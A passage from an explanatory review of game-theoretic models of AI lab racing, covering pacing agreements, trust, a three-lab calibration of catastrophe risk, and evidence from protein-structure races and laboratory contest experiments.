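A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can now race undetected for *L* units of time. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing, the firm has a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), which the rival can never close because both are then moving at full speed. A longer lag increases this lead and makes cheating more tempting, so between the two cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. The next table shows the longest lag at which pacing survives for the earlier numbers, assuming that the hazard is constant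 above the safety threshold.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing holds | Growth in a racing firm's profit over that time, if its rival stood still |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 19% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 48% |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 101% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 238% |

At a hazard of 0.6, a firm must be able to detect a breach before cheating could raise the other firm's profit by more than about a fifth. At 0.9, detection can be much slower because the danger discourages cheating. If the lag is longer than these limits, both firms would still earn more by pacing, but neither can rely on the other to do it, so secrecy puts them back in a prisoner's dilemma. Whether labs are in an assurance game can therefore depend on how well they can observe each other's research, as well as on the technology and the size of the prize.

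Firms can sustain pacing at any lag if the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff. Below the lower cutoff, they prefer to race, so pacing fails at every lag. If there is any lag at all, mutual racing is also an equilibrium at every level of risk, because a firm that slows down in secret can't make anyone safer while its rival is advancing the frontier. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator who works inside the company.

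### Doubts about whether a rival will ever stop

*Racing to Ruin* models trust more directly. Either of two firms can permanently stop development at any time. Only further development is dangerous, so the risk disappears once both have stopped. Each firm is either rational or a type that will never stop, and its rival doesn't know which. A firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay.

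In the paper's numerical example, a race lasts one unit of time on average before disaster strikes. If the delay averages two units, the result depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

- **Below about 9%:** no firm ever stops, in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- **From about 9% to 17%:** there is one equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately and another in which they never do.
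- **Above about 17%:** a firm may be willing to stop first, and two rational firms are less likely to race forever the more they trust each other. At 50% trust, the chance is at most about 4%.

The required trust is so low because stopping is extremely valuable in this example. Two firms that stop together get a payoff of 10 times their current profit, while two that race forever get about 1.2 times. Firms would need more trust if the danger were milder or growth were more profitable.

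In this model, getting news sooner that a rival has stopped can make cooperation harder. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is rational. If the news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, the firms can agree to stop together on a known date. Waiting for proof that the rival has stopped would mean racing on for a long time, so a firm that is going to stop may as well do so on the agreed date. If the average delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, the wait is short enough that each firm holds out for proof that the other has stopped, and both race to disaster. Below about 0.6 units, the news arrives so quickly that a firm can risk stopping first and expect a rational rival to follow.

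Longer lags make pacing harder in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* because they protect a firm that cheats, but they can make it easier in *Racing to Ruin* because they discourage a firm from waiting to see what its rival does before committing itself. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore backfire if labs distrust each other deeply, although a large enough improvement would help in both models. The monitoring would still need to cover labs' internal research, where a breach may start long before a product appears.

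### What makes cooperation likelier?

Askell and colleagues use a general two-player game to identify five conditions that make a company more willing to cooperate on safety:

- It is more confident that the other will cooperate.
- It expects more from mutual cooperation.
- It loses less if it cooperates and the other doesn't.
- It gains less by taking advantage of the other's cooperation.
- It expects a worse result if neither cooperates.

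A larger shared catastrophe makes a race worse for both labs, but in the one-shot game it makes holding back alone worse by the same amount. It therefore encourages restraint only by making racing against a careful rival less attractive. Reducing the loss from finishing second has no such offsetting effect. In the first table, at a 20% risk, it can lower the confidence a lab needs that its rival will hold back from 80% to 29%.

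Trust and incentives also reinforce each other. Askell and colleagues argue that if a company shows more trust in a rival, the rival should trust it more in return, and that a visible loss of trust should have the opposite effect. Some forgiveness can therefore keep one misunderstanding from starting a spiral of retaliation.

Cooperation on safety comes in degrees, so misunderstandings are likely. A lab may invest too little without realising it, and its rivals may be unable to tell whether it is keeping its promises. Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes that a firm knows exactly how fast safety is advancing and can recognise any breach once the lag is over. Actual labs would have to agree on what the safety threshold is before they could agree on whether one of them had passed it.

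### More labs, and labs that are behind

Fudenberg and Koh's argument that rational firms stop under perfect observation extends to any number of firms. Each firm knows that the rest will see it stop, and the last one still active would rather stop than carry on alone. But once labs doubt whether the others will stop, every additional lab adds to the doubt. In one case in the first table, a lab needs to be 80% sure that nobody else will build. If it has one rival, it must be 80% sure of that rival. If it has four rivals who decide independently, it must be about 95% sure of each, and with nine, about 98%.

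Labs may also be unevenly matched. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, or to pause for safety. Someone eventually wins whether or not the states pause. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while pausing lowers a state's chance of winning. The paper expresses the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

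Their formulas give evenly matched rivals an assurance game, in which each pauses only if it expects the other to, across a wide range of values. If losing the race without a catastrophe is worth nothing and small differences in capability matter a good deal, this range runs from a catastrophe about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good to one about 8.9 times as bad. Below that range both states race, and above it each pauses whatever the other does.

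Now suppose one state has a large enough lead to win 88% of the time when both race or both pause. Because the leader will probably win anyway, it pauses whatever its rival does once a catastrophe is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing against a leader that has paused, so it races until that ratio exceeds about 3.6. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Above 3.6, both pause without having to trust each other.

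A lead therefore replaces the problem of trust with the problem of a rival that is behind and has little to lose. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the follower also races, but only until it catches up. This adds no danger because the leader holds the frontier at the safety threshold and the follower stays below it. But the leader must be willing to give up its whole lead, and it has good reason not to if it doubts that the follower will stop once it catches up.

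### When labs disagree about the risk

Most of these models assume that everyone agrees on how dangerous racing is. Abraham and colleagues, for example, assume that both countries perceive the same risks and benefits. Real labs may disagree a great deal. As Askell and colleagues point out, a less cautious company sees less harm in exploiting its rivals' restraint. More cautious companies can foresee this, so they expect others to exploit their restraint. They also expect more harm if the incautious company gets ahead.

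In the earlier one-shot game, a lab loses nine times what it can win if there is a catastrophe, and as much as it can win if it comes second. Suppose lab A puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and lab B puts it at 5%. A would hold back if it were at least 44% sure that B would too. But B's estimate is below the 10% threshold, so B builds whatever A does. If A knows this, it builds too, even though it expects to lose 1.8 times what it could have won. One unconcerned lab is enough to prevent mutual restraint, even if more worried labs join.

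Labs that agree about the risk may still both build if each thinks the other disagrees. Suppose that A and B both put the risk at 20%, but each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other is unconcerned. Neither can be more than 40% sure that its rival will hold back, so both build. Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States and China are in a trust dilemma, on the assumption that both are rational and well informed about what superintelligence would mean. For assurance to work, each must also believe that the other is rational and well informed. Labs that agree without knowing it could find out by publishing their risk estimates, if they had reason to report them honestly.

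If B really does put the risk at 5%, publishing estimates won't help, but B might still accept a common rule. When both labs build, coming second would hurt B as much as winning would help it, so B expects no net gain from the race itself and a loss of 0.45 from the risk of catastrophe. It would rather both labs held back, but it won't hold back voluntarily. If coming second did B no harm, B would expect a small gain from the race, about 0.03, and would oppose the rule as well as refusing to hold back voluntarily.

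## How much of the racing comes from the prize and how much from the shared risk?

Gan models three labs that compete for a prize and share a risk, then removes each cause of racing in turn to see how much the labs slow down.

### Compute, danger and the prize

The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Throughout this period, each lab devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research and a fixed share of its choosing to capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

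A lab's computing power doubles every six months regardless of its choices. Quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles its pace, but research also speeds up as models improve, because they help to build their successors. A lab that uses half its computing power for research finishes in 18 months, while one that uses a quarter finishes in 22.1 months. The delay is short partly because the slower lab has more computing power by the time it reaches the later stages.

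The danger is that people lose control of AI. Each month a model is in use adds some risk, and so does each gain in capability when a lab trains a stronger one. Knowledge from safety research lowers both risks for every later model, and a year of research cuts them to about 36% of what they would have been. A lab that slows down spends more months exposed to each model but knows more about safety when it builds the next one. In the baseline, the extra knowledge outweighs the extra exposure. If labs learned nothing about safety over time, delay would only add risk, and even labs acting together would have no reason to slow down.

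A catastrophe at any of the three labs wipes out all of them. Otherwise, each lab ends up worth a fixed amount *B*, and one also wins a prize of 3*B* for commercial leadership. Each month that a lab arrives ahead of a rival multiplies its odds of winning the prize over that rival by about 1.08, so a year's lead multiplies them by about 2.5. If a lab arrives a year before two rivals that are level with each other, it has a 55% chance of winning.

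Each lab's expected payoff is:

e^(−*H*) × e^(−*rT*) × (*B* + 3*Bp*)

*H* is the cumulative hazard from all three labs, so e^(−*H*) is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. *T* is the month in which the lab finishes, *r* is a discount rate of 0.25% a month, and *p* is the lab's chance of winning the prize.

### When is another month of delay worth it?

Because a lab's chance of survival multiplies the rest of its payoff, the lab gains from waiting if that chance rises by a larger percentage than the rest of the payoff falls.

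Let *V* be the amount by which *H* falls when all three labs take a month longer. At the racing pace, *V* is about 8.3%, so a month's delay would raise the chance of survival from 25% to about 27%. *V* shrinks as the labs slow down because there is less danger left to remove. Safety knowledge cuts the risk from the strongest model to about 21% of its unprotected level after 18 months, and to about 0.3% after 69 months.

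Under a common rule, all three labs wait together. Their chances of winning the prize stay the same, and each loses only 0.25% from being paid a month later. The labs should therefore keep slowing down as long as *V* is above *r*.

A lab that waits alone faces a different calculation:

- Its own research causes only a third of the danger, so waiting raises the chance of survival by *V*/3.
- It loses the same 0.25% by being paid later.
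- Its chance of winning the prize falls from 33.3% to about 31.7%, which lowers the expected value of what it will own by about 2.5%.

It waits only if *V*/3 is at least 2.75%, which means that *V* must be at least 8.25%. With *N* labs, the condition is:

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *κ* is the strength of the contest (0.075 in the baseline), and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs could own at the end (one half). The 8.25% hurdle is the sum of 0.25% for discounting, 0.50% for the hazard externality and 7.5% for the contest. This total is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

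### Two causes that multiply

The table shows what happens when Gan removes each cause. Without the hazard externality, a lab counts all the harm its research does to the three labs, but it still competes for the prize. Without the contest, the labs win the prize by lottery, regardless of when they arrive.

| | Hurdle for a month's delay | Computing power in research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
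|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. The contest's share of that reduction depends on whether it is removed before or after the hazard externality. Removing the contest first gives 63 of the points, or 91%, and leaves 6 for the hazard externality. Removing the hazard externality first gives 42 points and leaves 27 for the contest, or 39%. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%.

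The order matters because the two causes multiply each other, so there is no single answer to how much of the race comes from each. The contest raises a lab's gain from saving a month elevenfold, from 0.25% to 2.75%. The hazard externality triples the hurdle, whatever the gain is, because the lab counts only a third of the harm. That tripling adds 6 points of risk when the hurdle starts at 0.25% and 42 when it starts at 2.75%.

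The risk that remains after each change is a more useful guide than the shares. In this scenario, removing the contest would leave a 12% chance of catastrophe, and making labs account for the harm they do to one another would leave a 33% chance.

The model's hazard externality is also narrower than the one in the commons account, because it covers only the harm that a lab does to its two rivals. In the earlier commons example, the public lost 24 times as much as the labs combined. If each lab here also had to answer for losses on that scale, and we ignore what the public gains from having AI sooner, a lab still competing for the prize would wait whenever *V* was above 2.75%/25, or 0.11%. That is lower than the hurdle under the common rule, so the chance of catastrophe would fall below 6% with the contest still in place. With this broader definition, removing either cause would eliminate most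 of the risk, and the order of removal would matter even more.

### Where the 75% and the 18 months come from

Both numbers come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that a group of AI forecasters published in August 2026. They suggested that independent assessors estimate each company's risk and that the government cap it. "For the sake of example", they supposed that a full-speed takeoff would last a year and a half and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover, and that the cap could reduce that chance to about 40%. They said they were highly uncertain about both how fast takeoff would be and how hard it would be to make AI safe.

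The model also uses the 40% figure to estimate how productive safety research is. It treats the figure as the risk that would remain if the labs paused for a year at the start and continued their safety research. This is a reinterpretation, because the forecasters were describing a regime of risk limits. No better number is available because, as Gan (2026) acknowledges in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe.

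The slow pace under the common rule is another result to treat with caution. A lab can finish with 0.06% of its computing power in research only because its total grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months, which makes 0.06% more than everything it had at the start. It is hard to see why labs would keep buying computing power at that rate if they were barely developing new models.

The common rule also assumes that no outsider overtakes the labs in the meantime. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. If the rule must not delay the labs by more than 12 months, the best option is to limit research to 7.7% of computing power, which leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

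### Where the strength of the contest comes from

Nobody has measured *κ* either. Gan assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then chooses the value of *κ* that makes them do so. At that pace *V* is 8.25%, while discounting and the hazard externality explain only 0.75%. The other 7.5% counts as the effect of the contest because the model includes no other cause.

Labs might hurry for reasons that have nothing to do with their rivals. Suppose there is no contest, but investors are impatient and discount the future at 33% a year instead of 3%. Saving a month is then worth 2.75% to a lab. The hazard externality triples this to 8.25%, so the labs race exactly as before, with the same 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule would now stop at a hurdle of 2.75%, where the chance is 33%. The whole 42-point gap would come from the hazard externality, though an observer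 would see labs moving at the same speed with or without the contest.

The assumption that half of computing power goes to research matters less. If the racing labs devoted 25% or 75% to research instead, removing the contest first would still close 90% or 92% of the gap, respectively. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites estimates that OpenAI spent about three-quarters of its computing budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, counts $4.1 billion for training models and $2.7 billion for running them at Anthropic in 2025, so research took about 60%.

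The assumed growth in computing power, doubling every six months or fourfold a year, is at the fast end of recent experience. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing at that rate in November 2026, while OpenAI's was tripling each year. Slower growth changes little here, since removing the contest first still closes 89% of the gap if computing power doubles only every 20 months.

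In the model, the labs' speed depends heavily on how decisive the contest is. If it were half as decisive, they would put 8% of their computing power into research and take 29 months, with a 49% chance of catastrophe. If it were twice as decisive, they would put all the computing power not used for safety, 95% of the total, into research and finish in less than 15 months. The model therefore makes a testable prediction that labs should slow down a great deal when being first becomes less valuable.

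### What if the risk is lower?

Gan treats 75% as the top of a plausible range and repeats the calculation for 25%, one group of forecasters' estimate of the chance of an AI takeover by 2100. At 25%, the labs still put half their computing power into research when they race.

| Chance of catastrophe when racing | 75% | 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Racing lab's hurdle for a month's delay | 8.3% | 1.7% |
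| Contest's share of the gap if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

On average, the hazard externality now explains more of the gap than the contest does. When the danger is lower, a month's delay reduces it by less, so a weaker prize is enough to explain why labs don't wait. The contest multiplies a lab's gain from saving a month by only about 2.3, down from eleven. The hazard externality still triples the hurdle because there are three labs.

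If the risk is 15%, removing the contest first closes only 35% of the gap, and if the risk is about 11.8%, it closes none. At any lower risk, discounting and the hazard externality alone would lead labs to put more than half their computing power into research, so no value of *κ* fits the assumed pace.

Some people in the field hold estimates that low. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5% to 10%, though they didn't ask about a full-speed takeoff, which is probably more dangerous than the average future respondents had in mind. Labs in the model act on the risk they believe in, so a lab whose leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 10% would race even with no prize to win. The case for blaming the contest is therefore strongest if labs think racing will probably end in disaster and race anyway.

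### Where the calibration breaks down

If the takeoff period would last less than about 13 months at full speed, using half the computing power is not an equilibrium, however weak or strong the contest is. A takeoff that short is a realistic possibility, since Gan cites forecasts with medians between 9 and 18 months. A shorter takeoff has the same total danger in fewer months, so each month of delay adds more exposure. In a 9-month takeoff, arriving a month later removes 11.0% of hazard by adding knowledge but adds 6.4% through exposure. In an 18-month takeoff, the figures are 10.8% and 2.6%.

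In the 9-month case, *V* also stops rising once research uses more than 16% of computing power. A lab whose rivals use half of theirs for research would then do better by almost stopping or by going as fast as it can than by matching them. If *κ* stays at its baseline value, the labs go as fast as they can, and removing the contest first still closes 91% of the gap. A short takeoff therefore rules out the assumed pace but doesn't weaken the contest.

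The calibration fails for a similar reason if more than about 79% of the danger comes from models being in use, since delay prolongs that part of the danger. It also fails if a year's pause at the start would leave the risk above about 49% instead of 40%, because safety research would then be too unproductive.

### What the labs in the model cannot do

A lab in this model can't choose how much to spend on safety research. If it could, it would move all the computing power that serves its customers into safety, because it earns nothing from them. The model can therefore predict only delay as a safety investment. Firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model choose between speed and safety, but that model doesn't separate the effect of the prize from the effect of the shared risk.

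The missing revenue is large. Anthropic alone took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Including it could change the results in either direction. Slowing down frees computing power to serve paying customers today, but hurrying lets a lab sell them a better model sooner. If better models mostly attract new spending, even a lab with no rivals has a reason to hurry, so competition between labs explains less of the racing. If better models mostly take customers from other labs, that income is part of the prize.

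The labs in Gan's model also can't react to one another, because each sets its research share only once. Yet three-quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the climb in capability, which takes only the last three months at full speed. A real lab could race at first and slow down near the end, or slow down only while its rivals did. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pace together because they respond to each other. In Gan's model, no lab can reward another for slowing down, so a lack of trust can't explain any of the racing.

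## Do past research races and experiments show overspending, haste and cut corners?

Nobody has measured how strongly the prize for leading affects frontier labs, but economists have studied other research races and run experiments in which volunteers compete for small sums. Race theory predicts that closely matched rivals spend more on research than is best for society, react to each other's progress and hurry at the expense of quality. The evidence is much stronger for haste than for overspending.

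### Too little research on average

Economists who estimate the returns to research mostly find that firms do too little of it. In *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (1998), Charles Jones and John Williams used a conservative estimate that research returns about 30% a year to society, and concluded that the best level of US research spending was at least two to four times the actual level. When they later added duplicated work and business stealing to their model, they still usually found too little research.

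Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, measured separately how one firm's research helps and harms other firms. They followed American firms from 1981 to 2001 and measured how similar the firms were in the technologies they patented and the products they sold. A firm's productivity and share value rose when firms with similar technology did more research, but its share value fell when firms with similar products did more, as it would if they were taking its customers.

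The benefits were much larger than the harm. An extra $100 of research raised output across all firms by about $55 a year, while the firm that paid for the research gained only about $21. Brian Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen repeated the analysis in 2019 with data up to 2015 and found gains of about $60 and $15. These figures account for business stealing, because the firm's gain includes sales taken from rivals and the gain across all firms excludes them.

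Such an average can still include wasteful races. If nine-tenths of research spending earned society 66% a year, and the rest went to races in which the last dollar earned society nothing, the average would be about 59%.

The estimates also leave out the risk of catastrophe. If frontier AI research earned the average return in the 2019 update, labs would be doing too little of it unless each extra $100 spent caused outsiders more than $45 a year in expected harm. Business stealing alone is therefore a weak reason to slow AI down. A stronger case would have to rest on the hazard externality, or on evidence that racing makes the work itself worse.

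### Do firms react to their rivals?

There is far more theory than empirical evidence on innovation races. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, name only three notable empirical studies, and their findings are mixed.

*Racing to Invest?* (Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson, 1994) used internal figures from ten large drug companies on their individual research programmes. If the companies were racing, one company's spending in an area should have responded to its rivals' spending there, but the link was weak. Spending depended more on scientific opportunity and on what each company was already good at. Companies also tended to succeed in the same areas at the same time. This suggests they learned from each other's discoveries, whereas in the common-pool model each discovery leaves less for everyone else.

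Josh Lerner found clearer signs of racing among makers of computer disk drives between 1971 and 1988, in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997). He judged who was ahead by how much data a drive could store in a given area. Firms that trailed the leader were the most likely to bring out a better drive. They were responding to their position, but not as in Harris and Vickers's model, where the leader works hardest.

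Neil Thompson and Jeffrey Kuhn (2020), in *Does Winning a Patent Race Lead to More Follow-On Innovation?*, looked for inventors who had tried to patent nearly the same thing at nearly the same time. They found that such races are common, particularly in information technology, and that winners later did more research in the same area than losers did. Winning can therefore be worth more than the patent itself, because it puts the winner in a better position for the next race.

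Drug companies can build on a rival's discovery, while disk drive makers mostly lose customers when a rival makes a better drive. Frontier labs can both learn from a rival's new model and lose customers to it, so neither industry is an obvious guide to how labs will react to a rival's progress.

### Hurried protein structures

The best evidence on haste comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually by growing a crystal of the protein and firing X-rays at it. They deposit the results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, along with standard measures of each structure's quality. This gives economists objective quality scores for thousands of similar projects, which they rarely have.

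In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist who spends longer on a project gets a better protein structure but runs a greater risk that someone else will publish first. The most important proteins attract the most teams, so the model implies that scientists will rush those projects the most and do their worst work on them.

To test this, Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein looked before anyone had solved it. They predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure in its first three years, using only facts known beforehand, such as the organism, the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction is rough, since it explains about 18% of the variation in citation rank. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th, in a sample of about 16,000 from university and company labs.

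High-potential structures had about a 10% chance of ending in a race between teams, compared with 6% for low-potential ones. After collecting the X-ray data, scientists finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months (11%) faster. These structures were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move an average structure down to roughly the 24th percentile.

Adjusting for protein size shrinks the quality gap by only a tenth, which suggests the gap isn't mainly due to important proteins being harder to solve. The gap is still about 0.5 standard deviations when Hill and Stein compare projects led by the same scientist, so it doesn't seem to arise just because careless scientists choose more glamorous projects. In that comparison, however, the difference in speed is no longer statistically significant.

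A better check uses scientists in the same field who have less reason to hurry. Structural-genomics groups receive public money to solve the structures of a wide variety of proteins and make the results available. Only about a fifth of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than four-fifths of everyone else's. These groups spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins, while other scientists spent less time on them. Quality fell as potential rose in both groups, by about 0.26 standard deviations in structural genomics and 0.65 elsewhere. The difference of about 0.4 is Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of how much competition lowers quality. They consider it conservative because structural-genomics groups may also care a little about being first.

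However, Hill and Stein also found that structures that actually ended in a race were almost exactly as good as the rest. They point out that scientists in this secretive field can't see whether they have a rival, so they respond to the chance of having one. To estimate the effect of that chance, Hill and Stein compare human proteins with those of other species, because human proteins have more medical uses and so attract more competition. Scientists finished the human structures about two months sooner, and the quality of those structures was about 0.2 standard deviations lower. This comparison works only if human proteins don't differ in other ways that affect quality, which is hard to prove. If Hill and Stein are right, scientists hurry when they think they might have a rival, even if they have none.

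### Haste or cut corners?

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a promising project. They told some that another team was almost certainly working on it, and others that almost certainly nobody else was. Those with a likely rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They also planned fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments or reviewing their computer code, but their score on these was only 3.4% lower.

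The scientists said they would hurry a great deal and cut corners a little. The drop was somewhat larger, between 5% and 10%, for repeating key experiments and running additional ones. Scientists may not like to admit, even anonymously, that they would skip checks. Only about one in ten of those contacted replied, and those who did may not be typical.

In a larger version with 8,237 scientists, competition shortened the planned time in every field, from ecology to optics, and reduced the planned number of checks in nearly all of them. Structural biology was unusual mainly in how much more scientists expected a rival when a project was important.

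After one team solves a protein's structure, other teams often solve it again, and these later versions close about three-quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. But the first improvement takes more than three years to arrive on average, and a better structure usually needs a new crystal and a new experiment. At $120,000 per structure, the repeats have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, depending on which ones count as repairs. Other estimates of the cost per structure widen the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion. Racing therefore led to overspending here because the first team hurried and other teams had to do the work again.

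In its early days, structural biology had a custom that limited racing. A team that had grown crystals of a protein could announce it, and others would usually leave that protein alone. The hard and uncertain part was over by then, so further competition would have added little except haste. The custom resembled the village rules for shared resources that Ostrom studied, and it broke down as newcomers entered the field and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

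### How much does the loser lose?

A race should be fiercer when second place is worth less. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) measured the penalty for coming second in 1,611 races in which two or more teams had finished the same structure before any of them had published. The losing teams were nearly as likely to publish as the winners, but they were 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, and their papers received 21% fewer citations. The loser therefore got about 44% of the two papers' combined citations, which is far from winner-take-all.

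Scientists think losing is much worse than this. Hill and Stein surveyed 915 of them, who expected on average that a beaten paper would get 59% fewer citations than the winner's, leaving the loser with 29% of the two papers' combined citations. The scientists also put the chance of being beaten between submitting a paper and publishing it at 25%, but it was about 3% in the data.

These scientists may therefore be racing for a prize that is smaller than they think. If so, better information about what losers keep might slow them down without any change to the rewards. But a scientist can lose more than citations to one paper. Scientists who lost a race received 17% fewer citations to their later work, and novices received 32% fewer. The main comparison also covers only teams that had already finished. Teams that learn of their defeat earlier may need to change their projects, and Hill and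 Stein found that such teams took 1.3 years longer to deposit their results.

Reputation also affected the split. A well-known lab that beat an obscure one got 66% of the citations, but an obscure lab that beat a well-known one got only 47%, so the well-known lab got more than half even when it finished second. If customers treat AI labs similarly, an established lab has less to fear from a newcomer launching first than the newcomer has from the established lab doing so.

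### Overspending in the laboratory

Economists can control the prize and the rules when they run a race in a laboratory. In the simplest kind of contest, players buy chances to win, and each player's chance equals their share of the total spending. If two players compete for 100 tokens, each spends 25 in equilibrium. Roman Sheremeta (2013) reviewed 30 such experiments in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* and found that players typically spent about 72% more than the equilibrium predicts. In this example, each player would spend 43 tokens, and together they would use up 86% of the prize instead of half. Some people seem to enjoy winning for its own sake, and others make mistakes, which a company's finance department might catch.

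In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (2018), Philippe Aghion and three colleagues had pairs of participants pay for chances to improve their technology one step at a time. When tied players earned less, and so had more to gain by getting ahead, they spent more on research, while players who were behind spent less. Both results fit models in which close rivals compete hard and those who fall behind become discouraged. They don't fit Lerner's findings on disk-drive makers, where trailing firms innovated the most.

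### How often do groups settle on the worse equilibrium?

Theory alone doesn't settle which of an assurance game's two equilibria players will reach. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil had groups of 14 to 16 people play a version in which each person picked a number from 1 to 7. Earnings depended on a person's own number and the lowest number in the group. Each person earned $1.30 if everyone picked 7 and $0.70 if everyone picked 1, but a person who picked 7 when somebody else picked 1 earned only $0.10.

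If everyone in a group picked 7, nobody had a reason to pick a lower number. Yet by the fourth round the lowest number picked had fallen to 1 in all seven groups, and by the tenth round 72% of people were picking 1. By contrast, most pairs who kept playing together settled on 7. In a group of 15, one nervous person who picks a low number makes it pointless for the others to pick a high one. The same problem arises in Polborn's model of AI firms, where the least careful firm determines the danger for all of them.

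Talking beforehand helps players reach the better outcome in at least some assurance games. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong and two colleagues had pairs of people play a stag hunt. Pairs who couldn't communicate almost always ended up in the worse equilibrium. When both players could first announce what they planned to do, about nine pairs in ten reached the better one, although the announcements weren't binding.

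AI labs would have more reason to doubt such announcements than the players in the experiment did. A player who chose the cautious option earned the same amount whatever the other player did, and so had nothing to gain by lying. An AI lab that plans to race gains if its rivals slow down.

### A race game with a safety choice

None of these games lets players trade safety for speed. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) added that choice. Two players develop a technology over many rounds. In each round, a player can work safely, which slightly reduces its earnings, or unsafely, which is faster. The first to finish wins a prize, and players who finish together share it. An unsafe player may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings, and the risk rises with the share of rounds it played unsafely.

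The table shows how the game changes with the level of danger when the final prize is far larger than all other earnings and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work. Payoffs are per unit of time, and a safe player that wins outright would earn 1. A safe player always loses to an unsafe one and earns nothing.

| Chance of a setback for an unsafe player | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Game |
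|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.60 | Deadlock |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.38 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.23 | Assurance game |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.08 | Assurance game |

When the risk is above 33%, both players earn more if both play safe. Han and colleagues simulated a population of players who tend to copy whoever earns more, and found that safe play takes over only when the risk is above about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, the population ends up playing unsafely, although everyone would earn more if all played safe.

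In this middle range, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma if the risk is below 67% and an assurance game if it is above. In the assurance game, a player does better by being safe only if it is confident enough that its rival will be safe too. It has to be 82% sure when the risk is 70%, but only 18% sure when the risk is 90%.

The results also depend on how long the race lasts. When the final prize is so distant that players care more about what they earn along the way, safe play wins at lower levels of risk than in a short race. Han and colleagues find cases in which players would be better off taking more risks than they do. A rule that helps in a short race for a huge prize could therefore do harm in a long one.

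### People in the race game

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested a version of this game on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online, paired them at random and analysed the choices of 338. Each race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and gave a higher immediate payoff. The player ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, but could then lose all their earnings from the race. The probability of that loss was the share of their choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

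| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that people who liked gambling would behave differently from those who didn't. The data supported neither prediction. People were somewhat less safe when the maximum was 10%, but the researchers added that version later, with participants from a different mix of countries. The difference is not statistically significant after adjusting for such factors.

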